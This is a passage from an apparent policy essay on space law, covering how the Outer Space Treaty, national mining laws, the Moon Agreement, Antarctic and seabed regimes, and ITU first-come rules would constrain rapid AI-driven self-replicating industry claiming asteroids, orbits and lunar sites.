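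Governments passed these laws largely to assure investors that they could sell what they paid to dig up. GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?* points out that the laws also shape the accepted meaning of "appropriation". Other countries are still following. Italy passed a space law in June 2025, and Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* treats it as part of a new generation of such legislation. Saudi Arabia has drafted regulations that cover space resources. Brazil's new space law allows for mining, but the country's delegate said that Brazil will not write detailed rules until there is broad international agreement.

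The United States and seven partners put the permissive reading into the Artemis Accords in 2020. In section 10, the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", and they promise to tell the UN and the public about their extraction. The word "inherently" implies that some extraction could be appropriation, perhaps because of its scale or because it shuts others out, but the Accords contain no test for telling which.

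NASA then tried to create a precedent by buying lunar soil. In December 2020 it agreed to buy small amounts from four companies for a total of $25,001, with one company charging only $1. Each company was to scoop up some soil, photograph it and transfer ownership to NASA on the Moon. Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* describes the purchases as a way to build a legal record. That record was still limited at the end of 2025. One company had gone bankrupt, ispace (which held two of the contracts through its Japanese and European branches) had crashed two landers, and the fourth company's rover had got stuck inside a lander that fell over. NASA had shown that companies will sign such contracts, but other states had not yet had to react to an actual sale.

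The meaning of Article II is still not fully settled, since many of the treaty's parties have not signed the Accords, and some parties object. At COPUOS in June 2025, several members argued that national mining laws are incompatible with Article II, according to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025). In April 2026, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, expressed concern about laws that allow the exploitation of celestial bodies for profit.

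The opposition is weaker than this suggests, though. India read out the bloc's statement but has signed the Artemis Accords. The United Arab Emirates belongs to the bloc and has its own mining law. A company that sold a few tonnes of lunar ice tomorrow would probably face some protests but few other consequences.

### The UN working group

COPUOS has been working on the question since 2021. The United States said then that it saw "neither a need nor a practical basis" for a comprehensive regime (Opinio Juris, *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses*, 2021), but it accepted a working group with a pragmatic plan. The group's five-year programme ends in 2027 (UNOOSA, *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*). By then it is supposed to recommend principles for the committee to approve by consensus, which the General Assembly might then adopt.

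The group has gone through a series of drafts since March 2025. Freeland and Ahmed (2025), in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, its chair and vice-chair, sorted the proposals of July 2025 into two parts. The first held ideas on which there seemed to be a general understanding. States would be free to carry out space resource activities, provided that they preserved free access to all areas and did not appropriate any part of space. The second part held ideas that lacked such support, and square brackets throughout marked disputed wording. Four disagreements matter most for first movers:

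- States disagree about whether extraction is appropriation. A clause copied from section 10 of the Artemis Accords sat in the second part, and Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that it still lacked general support that October.
- They disagree about what a resource is. Bracketed words in the draft would exclude orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy. Russia wants a definition that includes all of these, and celestial bodies themselves.
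- The United States considers it counterproductive to discuss sharing benefits before anyone has extracted resources on a large scale. The Group of 77 and Brazil want to discuss it now, while there is still something to bargain over.
- Britain wants "should" rather than "shall" throughout, to make clear that the principles do not bind anyone. Iran wants them to lead eventually to a binding legal framework, and one member proposed a special international body to monitor compliance.

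The Orange County Bar Association's *Lunar Space Resource Utilization* (2025) doubts that the draft can win over the main space powers, partly because its phrase "equitable access" recalls the Moon Agreement, which those powers never ratified. The group is still working, and in April 2026 it agreed to hold up to six more meetings before the Legal Subcommittee's next session in April 2027, according to the United Nations transcript of the chair's report. Freeland published a consolidated draft in September, and the first of those meetings took place on 24 September. Ünüvar, a space lawyer at the University of Exeter, notes in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026) that the consolidated draft selects, combines or removes many of the earlier alternatives, though states can still change it.

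All COPUOS members must then agree to the principles, and in June they could not even agree on the committee's own report. France hopes that UNISPACE IV, a UN space conference planned for 2027, will also produce clear guidelines on space resources.

The dispute over satellite photography gives some idea of what to expect. When satellites began to photograph other countries, many governments without satellites wanted a right to refuse. After a decade of talks, COPUOS produced non-binding principles that did not include this right, and by then satellites had been taking pictures for years. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* (2019) finds much the same geographic split and distributional politics in today's argument over mining. If the working group succeeds, it will probably produce similar principles that confirm mining is allowed, ask miners to be open and considerate,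 and postpone the question of how much they may take.

### A company that mines the asteroids

Suppose a company registers in a country with a mining law and sends machines to the asteroids that are easiest to reach. The machines mine and refine metal, build solar collectors and release them into orbit around the Sun. Some of the power goes into building more machines. After some years the company has used up most of the accessible asteroids. It has never claimed an asteroid, and it tells the UN where it is working.

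A few asteroids would be enough. Eros, a near-Earth asteroid 34 kilometres long, has a mass of about 6.7 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions for Mercury, Eros alone would provide enough material for 840 million square kilometres of solar collectors. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, they would supply about 380,000 terawatts, or 19,000 times what humanity uses now.

The treaty's rules apply to this company as follows.

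| What the company does | Position under the Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|
| Starts work | Needs authorisation and continuing supervision from its own state |
| Lands and digs | Free under Article I; the ore becomes its property only on the permissive reading |
| Keeps machines on an asteroid for years | Allowed as use, forbidden as occupation, with no test to separate them |
| Digs away an entire asteroid | Unsettled |
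| Puts collectors in orbit around the Sun | Free under Article I, in any number |
| Refuses to sell power to a rival | No rule |
| Declares an asteroid its own | Forbidden |

The strict reading would make the project illegal from the first tonne. But the company's home state adopted the permissive reading when it passed its mining law, and the treaty has no court that could overrule that state. If the state became uneasy, the company might move to a more permissive one. GIS Reports expects some companies to look for the countries with the lightest rules.

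The permissive reading works best on a large body such as the Moon, where a company can take material and leave the place behind. But a company could mine a small asteroid until nothing is left for anyone else to visit, and it is hard to see what more a state could do to appropriate it. A lawyer could reasonably argue that this is appropriation "by any other means", whatever the company says about its intentions.

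The company's lawyers could cite a legal definition, quoted in The Space Review, under which celestial bodies are natural objects that people cannot move out of their natural orbits. On that definition, an asteroid small enough to tow is not a celestial body, so Article II would not protect it and the company could own it. NASA has already funded work on capturing objects in space. In 2023, it gave a company called TransAstra a contract to build an inflatable bag that could envelop one. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* connects the contract with the right of capture, a doctrine from mining law on Earth. The definition would also remove more asteroids from Article II's protection as towing technology improved, which seems a good reason for states to reject it.

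One proposal in the July 2025 draft would deal with this case directly by asking states to avoid exhausting an area's resources and to avoid "the destruction of a celestial body in which space resources are located". Freeland and Ahmed listed it among the ideas without general support. The first part of the draft includes a weaker clause, under which miners restore the areas they have worked, but only "to the greatest extent practicable", and an asteroid that has been made into solar panels cannot practicably be restored.

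The treaty would restrict the company less once it began building the collectors. Article XII lets other states visit installations on celestial bodies but not free-floating collectors, so the right to inspect would end as the company used up each asteroid. Sunlight is not a resource under the draft's bracketed definition, and Article I lets anyone use it. Article VIII protects ownership of objects launched from Earth. Its wording applies less clearly to objects that machines build in orbit from asteroid metal, but no state would have a better claim to them than the company.

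So the company would control most of the usable material near the Earth, and an enormous supply of power, without being sovereign. Sovereignty is a right to govern a place and keep others out. The company wouldn't need that right, because it would own the machines, and the asteroids it had mined would no longer exist. A state that arrived later would still have every freedom in Article I, but it would have free access only to the asteroids that remained. Chile and Colombia are already worried about a milder version of this. Chile's delegate told the subcommittee in April that how non-appropriation applies in practice depends on what each state can afford to do. Colombia's delegate warned that mining could lead to "concentration or de facto appropriation" by those with the greatest capacity.

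Other states could try to use Article II to stop the company before it got that far. Their best argument would be that permanently shutting everyone else out is appropriation, even if each separate mine is lawful use. Bracketed wording in the July 2025 draft would help them, since it would forbid appropriating "any part of" space "directly or indirectly". But they would have to say at which asteroid lawful mining became appropriation, and any choice would seem arbitrary. The first mines would look like the small operations that most governments already accept. If mining doubled every year, it would go from 1% of the material to all of it in about the time the working group will have needed to agree on non-binding principles, if it finishes on time.

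Under the American law, the miner owns the extracted material outright, with no date on which it returns to common use. Cancelling the licence would stop further digging, but the company would keep the collectors it had already built and could build more from the material it had in stock.

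## Treaties that postpone a decision

By the time other governments objected to the asteroid company, it would already have its machines in place and could cite its licence. States can try to avoid this by agreeing how they will make decisions about a resource before anyone can exploit it. They did this for Antarctica in 1959, the Moon in 1979 and the deep seabed in 1982.

Such agreements should, in theory, be fairly easy to reach. 80,000 Hours argues that any one country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive into the distant future, so it has less reason to bargain hard over gains that would come only then. It might even vote for whatever suits other countries best, to look cooperative while giving up little. 80,000 Hours adds that this may not hold in practice, and the three treaties do have a mixed record.

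### The Moon Agreement

Article 11 of the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Under this principle, an area's resources belong to humanity and an international regime should manage them. Anyone who wants to exploit them must follow the international community's rules, unlike on the high seas, where anyone may fish without asking. The agreement covers every celestial body in the solar system except the Earth, so it would also apply to asteroids.

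Article 11 leaves those rules to a future regime, which the parties promise to set up when exploitation "is about to become feasible". This is a trigger clause, a commitment that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. The regime would have to share the benefits equitably, which need not mean equally, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

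No one is responsible for declaring that mining is about to become feasible. The closest mechanism is a review conference, which would have to consider setting up the regime in light of new technology. A third of the parties (six of the seventeen) must request a conference, and a majority (nine) must agree. The parties have never held one.

The agreement is also unclear about what miners may do in the meantime. It bars anyone from owning resources "in place", which supporters of mining take to mean that someone can own ore once it has been dug up. McGill's *The Moon Agreement*, a commentary by two space lawyers, notes that Article 11 can also be read as requiring the regime to come before any extraction. The text has no explicit moratorium, so a party that started mining before then could reasonably argue that it had not breached the agreement.

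Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed the Moon Agreement. LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* attributes this mainly to the common heritage clause. In 1980 the L5 Society, an American group that advocated space colonies, lobbied the US Senate against joining because it expected an international regime to deter private investors. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) consider most of the criticism of the clause unjustified.

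The two powers may have wanted little from the Moon treaty talks from the start. McGill's commentary quotes a declassified 1971 memorandum from the US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Soviet officials had asked the United States to support their draft treaty. The memorandum calls the draft redundant and describes it "largely as a time consumer", but adds that the United States would support it. The commentary suggests that both powers wanted to keep COPUOS too busy to get in their way. The memorandum is eight years older than the final text, so it cannot explain why they rejected that text.

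The Moon Agreement entered into force in 1984, after just five ratifications. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, gave notice in January 2023 and left a year later, becoming the first state to withdraw from any of the five UN space treaties. It gave no reason, but it had signed the Artemis Accords less than six months before giving notice. In *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, Listner suggests that it joined to secure a seat in any future talks about property in space, and left because the treaty stood in the way of a mining law like the one its rival, the United Arab Emirates, already had.

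That left the seventeen parties on the United Nations list of January 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* showed no further departures by June 2026. (It also lists Colombia, apparently by mistake, since the declaration it prints is the one Colombia attached to the Outer Space Treaty.) McGill's commentary predicted that losing Australia or Mexico would be fatal to the agreement, and both have stayed. But at least nine of the seventeen, including Australia, Mexico, Chile and the Netherlands, have also signed the Artemis Accords, whose signatories intend to extract resources without waiting for a new regime. The current COPUOS talks on space resources do not use Article 11.

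### Frozen claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of a British one. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing, but they recognised no one else's claims and reserved the right to make their own.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left all these disagreements unresolved. Under Article IV, no party gives up its claim by joining, and no party has to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does, including running a station for sixty years, can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

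Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes the legal reward for arriving first more clearly than the Outer Space Treaty does. States can ignore a rival's claim in Antarctica without making the kind of formal objection that Colombia's claim in orbit drew. The Antarctic Treaty also lets its consultative parties, the states that do substantial research there, inspect any station at any time, whereas the Outer Space Treaty requires advance notice of visits to stations on celestial bodies.

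The Antarctic Treaty does not mention mining. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, the consultative parties asked their companies to hold off while governments negotiated rules, and by 1988 they had a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. It could not enter into force unless all seven states with territorial claims in Antarctica ratified it, and in 1989 Australia and France refused, largely on environmental grounds. In 1991 the parties instead adopted the Madrid Protocol, whose Article 7 prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

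Many people believe that this ban expires in 2048. It has no expiry date. The Protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998, and after fifty years any consultative party may ask for a conference to review it. Lifting the ban through such a conference would take several further steps:

1. A majority of all parties would have to vote for the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That is twenty of them.
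2. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties would then have to ratify it, including every one of the 26.
3. The change would have to include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable, and on what conditions. The ban continues until such a regime is in force.

Before 2048 the consultative parties can change the Protocol only if they all agree, and after that the vote becomes somewhat easier. The Protocol also has a withdrawal clause, which the United States insisted on in 1991. If a conference adopts a change and it has not entered into force within three years, any party may leave on two years' notice. A party could therefore leave in about 2053 at the earliest, and only after twenty of the 26 had voted to allow mining.

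The ban has held, but nobody has seriously challenged it. Ice up to several kilometres thick covers most of the continent, and no company has found a deposit that would be profitable to mine. Nobody knows whether the Protocol would survive a discovery that made mining very profitable.

### The seabed authority

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized lumps called nodules, which contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. They grow a few millimetres in a million years, so nobody can undo their removal.

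The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. Under Article 137, nobody can acquire rights to its minerals except through the Convention's own system, which the International Seabed Authority runs. A company needs a state to sponsor it and a contract from the Authority. An applicant proposes an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half of it for latecomers, either developing countries or the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise.

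This protects latecomers more directly than anything in the Moon Agreement or the Antarctic Treaty, but it has not worked quite as its designers hoped. Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, sponsored contracts in the reserved areas, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, now owns both contractors.

The original rules also capped production, obliged companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and let a future conference change the system without every member's consent. President Reagan refused to sign, and most industrial countries stayed out. By the early 1990s metal prices had fallen and nobody expected to mine soon, which made agreement easier. The 1994 Implementation Agreement dropped the production caps and compulsory technology transfers, postponed the Enterprise, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries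 then joined. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it.

The 1994 agreement also contains a trigger clause. If a state says that one of its companies intends to apply for a mining contract, the council has two years to finish the rules. If it misses the deadline, it must consider the application anyway. Nauru invoked this clause in 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The council missed the 2023 deadline and postponed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that more than forty governments support a moratorium.

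The Metals Company then turned to American law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed permits, including for international waters, and within days the company applied under a 1980 law. Congress had passed that law while the Convention was still being negotiated, expecting the United States to join, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*. By then NOAA, the American ocean agency that administers the law, had issued exploration licences but never a permit for commercial mining. It has consolidated its review of licences and permits since January 2026, according to its *Deep Seabed Mining*.

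NOAA has since certified an exploration application from the company. Conservation groups sued in September, arguing that the agency had kept the relevant studies from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The seabed leases that the United States awarded in November are separate because they lie in its own waters.

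Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental harm in advance, whether or not it joins the Convention. Mining stirs up sediment that drifts out of the licensed area, so a licence cannot confine the damage to that area. But these duties govern how a company mines, and they do little for a country that wanted a share of the nodules.

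### Why the three turned out differently

The three regimes differ on four conditions that affect whether a postponed decision holds.

| Condition | Antarctica | The Moon | Deep seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value at signing | None known in 1959, speculative in 1991 | None in sight | High hopes in the 1970s, low by 1994 |
| Capable actors | Twelve active states, all of which signed | Two, neither of which signed | A few industrial countries, most of which joined after 1994 |
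| Who judges that the time has come | All 26 states of 1991 together | A majority of the parties, which has never tried | Any one state with a company that wants to apply |
| What a holdout can do | Little without the help of members | Mine under the Outer Space Treaty | License mining itself, if it can find ports and buyers |

Low commercial value helped all three, but it cannot explain why the Antarctic Treaty succeeded and the Moon Agreement did not, since neither place was worth mining. The Antarctic Treaty gave each of its 1959 signatories something immediately. Claimants kept their claims, scientists kept their access, and each superpower gained assurance that the other would not put missiles there. The Moon Agreement offered the space powers nothing in 1979 that the Outer Space Treaty had not already given them, and it called for them to share future profits.

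The number of capable actors seems to matter less than whether they know who will gain most. In 1959 nobody could tell which country would gain most from Antarctica's minerals, if it had any. In the 1970s everyone knew which countries had the companies and ships to mine the seabed, and those countries objected to the rules.

The judging condition matters mainly because of what happens when nobody agrees. In Antarctica, the ban stays in place. On the seabed, an applicant can ask for a contract before the rules are finished, although the council has so far avoided granting one. On the Moon, the main space powers remain free to mine because they never joined the treaty. A country that wants to stop an irreversible act should care far more about this default than about the wording of the trigger.

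Holdouts from the seabed regime are still open to pressure because they have to bring their nodules ashore. *Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) proposes copying the measures that states use against illegal fishing, such as closing ports to the ships and markets to the catch. These measures put pressure on countries that never agreed to the rules, but they would also need a stronger Authority. *Four Alternative Scenarios of Commons in Space* (Yap, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) treats the seabed regime as a possible model for space mining, but notes widespread doubts about its ability to monitor mining and enforce its rules, and concerns about the influence of the companies it regulates.

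### An AI treaty signed today

Commercial interests would be a fairly small obstacle to a treaty on AI-driven expansion if states signed it now. Self-replicating industry in space doesn't exist yet, so no company earns money from it. But companies already have plans for lunar water and orbital data centres, and they would lobby against rules that interfered with those plans.

There are also few capable actors. The United States and China lead in AI, and both launch their own astronauts. Each might prefer that nobody expand rapidly rather than risk the other doing so first, much as the superpowers preferred an empty Antarctica to one with the other's missiles in it. However, a government confident of its lead would have little reason to wait, like the seabed mining countries of the 1970s, which had a good idea of who would win. The United States already sees no need for new binding agreements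 on space.

Finding someone to judge whether the trigger has been met would be harder. "About to become feasible" is a difficult standard to apply even to lunar ice, where the machines are large and slow and the launches are public. For an industry that AI designs, a few companies would hold the best evidence and may not want to publish it, as Anthropic's redactions to the METR assessment showed. Access to that evidence would be even more important under some proposals, which would tie the trigger to AI progress itself.

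There would also be very little time to act on the judgment. The seabed clause allows two years to finish the rules. In two years, an industry that doubles every year grows fourfold, and one that doubles every month grows almost 17 million-fold. More than five years have passed since Nauru invoked the clause, and the rules are still unfinished. An industry doubling every month could use up a mass equal to Mercury's in that time.

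Holdouts are the worst problem. A seabed miner needs a port and a customer, but a company that turns asteroids into more machines needs neither once its industry can supply itself. Until then it needs rockets, launch sites and computer chips from Earth, and other states can refuse to supply some of these. A treaty that postpones the decision would therefore have to follow the Antarctic model, with a ban that lasts until states agree on a regime, and it would have to apply before the first self-copying machine is launched. The country most likely to build that machine first would have the most to lose by accepting the ban.

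## First-come rules for orbits, frequencies and lunar sites

States have allocated radio frequencies and places in orbit since the 1960s, mostly to whoever asks first, through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The ITU has a queue, a public register and deadlines, so its record is the best evidence of how first-come rules work when places run short. Good sites on the Moon are scarcer than frequencies, and there is no similar queue for them.

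### How a filing works

Two satellites that use the same frequency over the same ground can drown each other out, so one of them has to give way. Under the ITU's constitution, frequencies and orbits are limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access. In most bands, though, priority depends on what the ITU calls a "first come, first served" procedure. Karina (2024), in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, sets out the steps for staff of national regulators:

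1. A government files a plan with the ITU. Companies cannot file for themselves, so an American company goes through the FCC, the US communications regulator. The day on which the ITU receives the complete filing decides its place in the queue.
2. The ITU takes about four months to check the plan against its rules, work out whose networks it might disturb, and publish the result. Other governments then have four months to comment.
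3. The newcomer must negotiate with the governments ahead of it in the queue, including those that have filed but not yet launched anything.
4. Once a satellite is working in orbit, its government notifies the ITU, which enters the frequencies in a master register. Everyone who files later has to take that entry into account.

The whole process must finish within seven years of the filing, or the filing lapses.

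An earlier filer cannot veto a later one. If talks between them fail, the ITU can still register the newcomer, as long as its government shows that it tried to reach agreement and stops any harmful interference. Filing first therefore gives weaker rights than owning the frequency, but if the two systems interfere, the later one has to switch off.

### Paper satellites

Filing costs little compared with building a satellite, and priority starts years before launch. Governments soon began filing for satellites they had no firm plans to build, known as paper satellites. In 1988 Tonga, with about 100,000 people, filed for sixteen positions in the geostationary orbit. Other operators protested, and Tonga settled for a handful, which it leased out. A conference paper on the website of Thailand's telecoms regulator, NBTC (2015), describes governments that filed for a position every one to three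 degrees along parts of the orbit, leaving later applicants uncertain for up to seven years.

Countries without satellites complained instead that the orbital slots would be taken before they could use them. In December 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, signed the Bogotá Declaration. They argued that the geostationary orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity and so is not part of outer space, and each claimed the stretch above its own territory. This is poor physics, since every orbit around the Earth depends on its gravity, and the countries that launched satellites ignored the claim. Colombia's 2024 declaration revives the claim.

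The equatorial countries' complaint about first-come allocation had more effect than their claim to the orbit. The ITU's members drew up plans that set aside part of the spectrum for every country, first for television satellites in 1977 and then for other communications satellites in 1988. Each country has its own position in the geostationary orbit and a fixed amount of spectrum, reserved for it to use at any time, even if it cannot launch a satellite yet. The ITU's constitution also requires members to consider the "geographical situation of particular countries", which looks like a concession to equatorial countries.

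A reserved position may sit empty for decades, and the ITU acknowledges in its guide that efficiency and equity are not always compatible. Reserving positions is also hard in low orbit, where a satellite passes over much of the world every day. A geostationary satellite stays over one spot, so planners can count and assign positions.

### The deadlines of 2019

Low orbit therefore stayed first-come, and constellations of thousands of satellites made the old loophole much bigger. Under the old practice, one satellite was enough to hold the frequencies for thousands more that might never fly, as Main Engine Cut Off's *ITU Updates Megaconstellations Milestones* (2019) pointed out. An ITU conference closed the loophole that year for the main commercial bands. According to the ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems*, an operator now has to launch in stages after the first seven years:

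- 10% of the constellation within nine years of filing
- 50% within twelve years
- all of it within fourteen years

If an operator falls behind, the ITU cuts its registered total to a multiple of the number of satellites it has in orbit. The multiple is ten after nine years, two after twelve years, and one after fourteen years. A government that filed for 100,000 satellites and had 4,000 in orbit after nine years would keep rights for 40,000.

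The United States sets its own deadlines, which the FCC rewrote in July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026) describes two tracks for constellations. Operators that apply together in a "processing round" get priority over later systems. In return, they must launch half their satellites within six years and the rest within nine, and post a $10 million bond that shrinks as they launch. Operators outside a round get no priority, post no bond, and follow the ITU's slower timetable, counted from the date of the licence. Its first deadline is easy to meet, since one satellite kept in orbit for 90 days is enough (DLA Piper, 2026).

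The bond is the same for a constellation of any size. An earlier version of the formula would have required larger bonds for larger constellations, and Amazon calculated that a constellation of 15,000 satellites would have needed a $135 million bond. The FCC (2026) chose a flat amount partly because it did not want to discourage large constellations.

### A million satellites

In January 2026, Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* estimated that half a million satellites would be in orbit by the end of the 2030s if companies launched everything in their FCC filings. A week later SpaceX applied to launch a million more, which would serve as solar-powered data centres for AI and communicate mainly by laser.

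SpaceX described the plan as a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Using the Sun's full power would take a Dyson swarm. If each satellite generated 100 kilowatts, a million of them would produce 0.1 terawatts, about half a percent of what humanity uses now. That output would have to double 52 times to match the Sun's.

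SpaceX had asked the FCC to exempt it from both the deadlines and the bond. The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026 but still set deadlines (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). No other company has yet won approval for orbital data centres. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists three other large American plans, from Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space. China is also filing on this scale. In the last days of December 2025, the ITU received a Chinese institute's plans for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each.

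The table shows what the deadlines would require. For the three pending American applications, it assumes the FCC grants them in 2027 on Starmind's terms. For the Chinese filings, it uses the ITU's 2019 timetable.

| Constellation | Status | First 10% | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Starmind | Approved | 100,000 by November 2035 | 500,000 by November 2038 | 1,000,000 by November 2040 |
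| Starcloud | Pending | 8,800 by 2036 | 44,000 by 2039 | 88,000 by 2041 |
| Blue Origin | Pending | 5,160 by 2036 | 25,800 by 2039 | 51,600 by 2041 |
| Cowboy Space | Pending | 2,000 by 2036 | 10,000 by 2039 | 20,000 by 2041 |
| Two Chinese constellations | Filed with the ITU | 19,343 by late 2034 | 96,714 by late 2037 | 193,428 by late 2039 |

SpaceX also has permission for 15,000 second-generation Starlink internet satellites. Half are due by December 2028 and the rest by December 2031, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*. In October 2026, the FCC approved another 15,000, which would fly very low and connect directly to phones and other devices (SatNews, 2026).

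S&P Global (2026) counted about 17,000 satellites in orbit in July 2026. If SpaceX only just met each Starmind deadline, it would have to add 250,000 satellites a year between 2038 and 2040, or nearly 700 a day. At 60 satellites per rocket, as on the first big Starlink launch in 2019, that would take more than eleven launches a day. SpaceX made about 165 launches in all of 2025.

Much of this will probably never fly. Shi and Christensen note that SpaceX's own stock-market filing describes the technology as unproven and the business as uncertain. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), it is very unlikely that even a tenth of new data-centre capacity will go into orbit in the next few years. If that is right, many of these satellite filings are the latest paper satellites, and the deadlines will work as the ITU intended.

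If SpaceX keeps to schedule, the deadlines protect very little. The ITU's rules cover radio, and Starmind would mostly use lasers. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the satellites are allowed to use radio only for backup and emergencies, without protection from interference. A rival therefore has little reason to want SpaceX's frequencies.

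Rivals would want "dawn-dusk" orbits for their sunlight, because a satellite there follows the line between day and night and is almost never in shadow. Such orbits appear in five of the nine plans that Shi and Christensen list. They fill only a narrow band, and nobody allocates places in it. Later operators would have to fit around whatever was already there, and the risk of collisions would grow as the band filled up. Shi and Christensen warn that approving constellations this large could limit access for other operators, present and future.

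### The Moon's best ground

Sunlight is even scarcer on the Moon, where night lasts two weeks in most places. But near the poles, the Sun circles close to the horizon, and a few high ridges stay lit for most of the year. The floors of nearby craters have been dark for billions of years and probably hold ice. Anyone building a base would want both the sunlight for power and the ice for water.

In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues estimated that the best ridges on the Moon cover about one square kilometre in total, out of a lunar surface of 38 million. They imagined a country setting up a solar telescope on one of these ridges. The telescope would work only if nobody disturbed it, so everyone else would have to stay away. The country would in effect have taken the ridge for scientific research, which the Outer Space Treaty specifically protects.

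The United States and China are both aiming for the Moon's south pole. The Belfer Center reports that in March 2026 NASA announced a $20 billion plan for a permanent outpost and that it expects to land astronauts in early 2028, while China plans a base by the mid-2030s. Neither country needs the other's agreement to choose a site.

In August 2025 NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to have a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor ready to launch to the Moon by the end of 2029. In his directive, he noted that China and Russia planned a lunar reactor and warned that the first country to install one might declare a "keep-out zone" that would hinder American plans. With a reactor, a base would not need a sunlit ridge, but the radiation would give the reactor's owner a real reason to keep people away. NASA's designers have generally put such a reactor about a kilometre from the crew.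 A circle of that radius covers 3.1 square kilometres, three times the area of all the best-lit peaks together.

### Safety zones

The United States had already helped to write rules for zones of this kind. Section 11 of the Artemis Accords defines a safety zone as the area in which an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably cause harmful interference. Signatories make these commitments:

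- **Size:** it should fit the operation and its surroundings, and follow accepted scientific and engineering principles.
- **Duration:** the zone changes as the operation changes, and ends when the operation does.
- **Notice:** the operator promptly tells the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General when it sets up, alters or ends a zone, and explains the basis for it to any signatory that asks.
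- **Entry:** other signatories give notice and coordinate before they operate inside a zone.

One argument for safety zones is that landing craft blast dust at nearby equipment. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, an old American probe, the lander's exhaust sandblasted the probe. A landing that close to a working base could wreck it or kill someone. The Outer Space Treaty already requires states to show due regard for one another and to consult before they interfere, and a safety zone marks where that duty applies. The law of the sea lets coastal states set safety zones of up to 500 metres around oil platforms, and nobody takes this to mean that the state owns the water. Section 11 does not allow an operator to refuse entry to anyone.

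The legal case for safety zones seems to me to have real merit on an empty plain, but the best lunar sites are not on empty plains. When the Sun is a degree and a half above the horizon, a solar panel ten metres tall casts a shadow about 380 metres long. An operator already on a ridge could therefore have an honest objection to almost anything a newcomer wanted to build there. The operator would also have drawn its own safety zone. The Artemis Accords set no maximum size for these zones, provide no referee, and set no time limit except the end of the operation, which may never come for a permanent base. The newcomer would still have a legal right of access but nowhere to land.

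Each argument is right about some sites, depending on how scarce they are. Coordination is a small burden on a latecomer if there is another crater just as good ten kilometres away. If there isn't, a duty to coordinate with whoever is there already works much like a duty to ask the owner. Duffy's directive suggests that the US government clearly recognises this when the zone is Chinese. China has not signed the Accords, so it has promised neither to respect American zones nor to keep its own to a reasonable size.

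### A right that lapses

The ITU's most useful idea for limiting expansion is that a claim expires if nobody uses it. Unused claims return to the common pool on a known date, and nobody has to prove bad faith. Without such a rule, a government could file for every asteroid and hold them all without using any. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, because other countries can track satellites from the ground.

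The same rule rewards speed. Suppose two operators each file for a million satellites and launch the first one immediately. One doubles its fleet every year and the other every month. After nine years, the slower operator has 512 satellites, and the ITU's formula cuts its rights to 5,120. The faster one reaches a million in twenty months, before any deadline. A self-replicating industry would easily meet the timetable, while a country that built its satellites in ordinary factories might lose its place.

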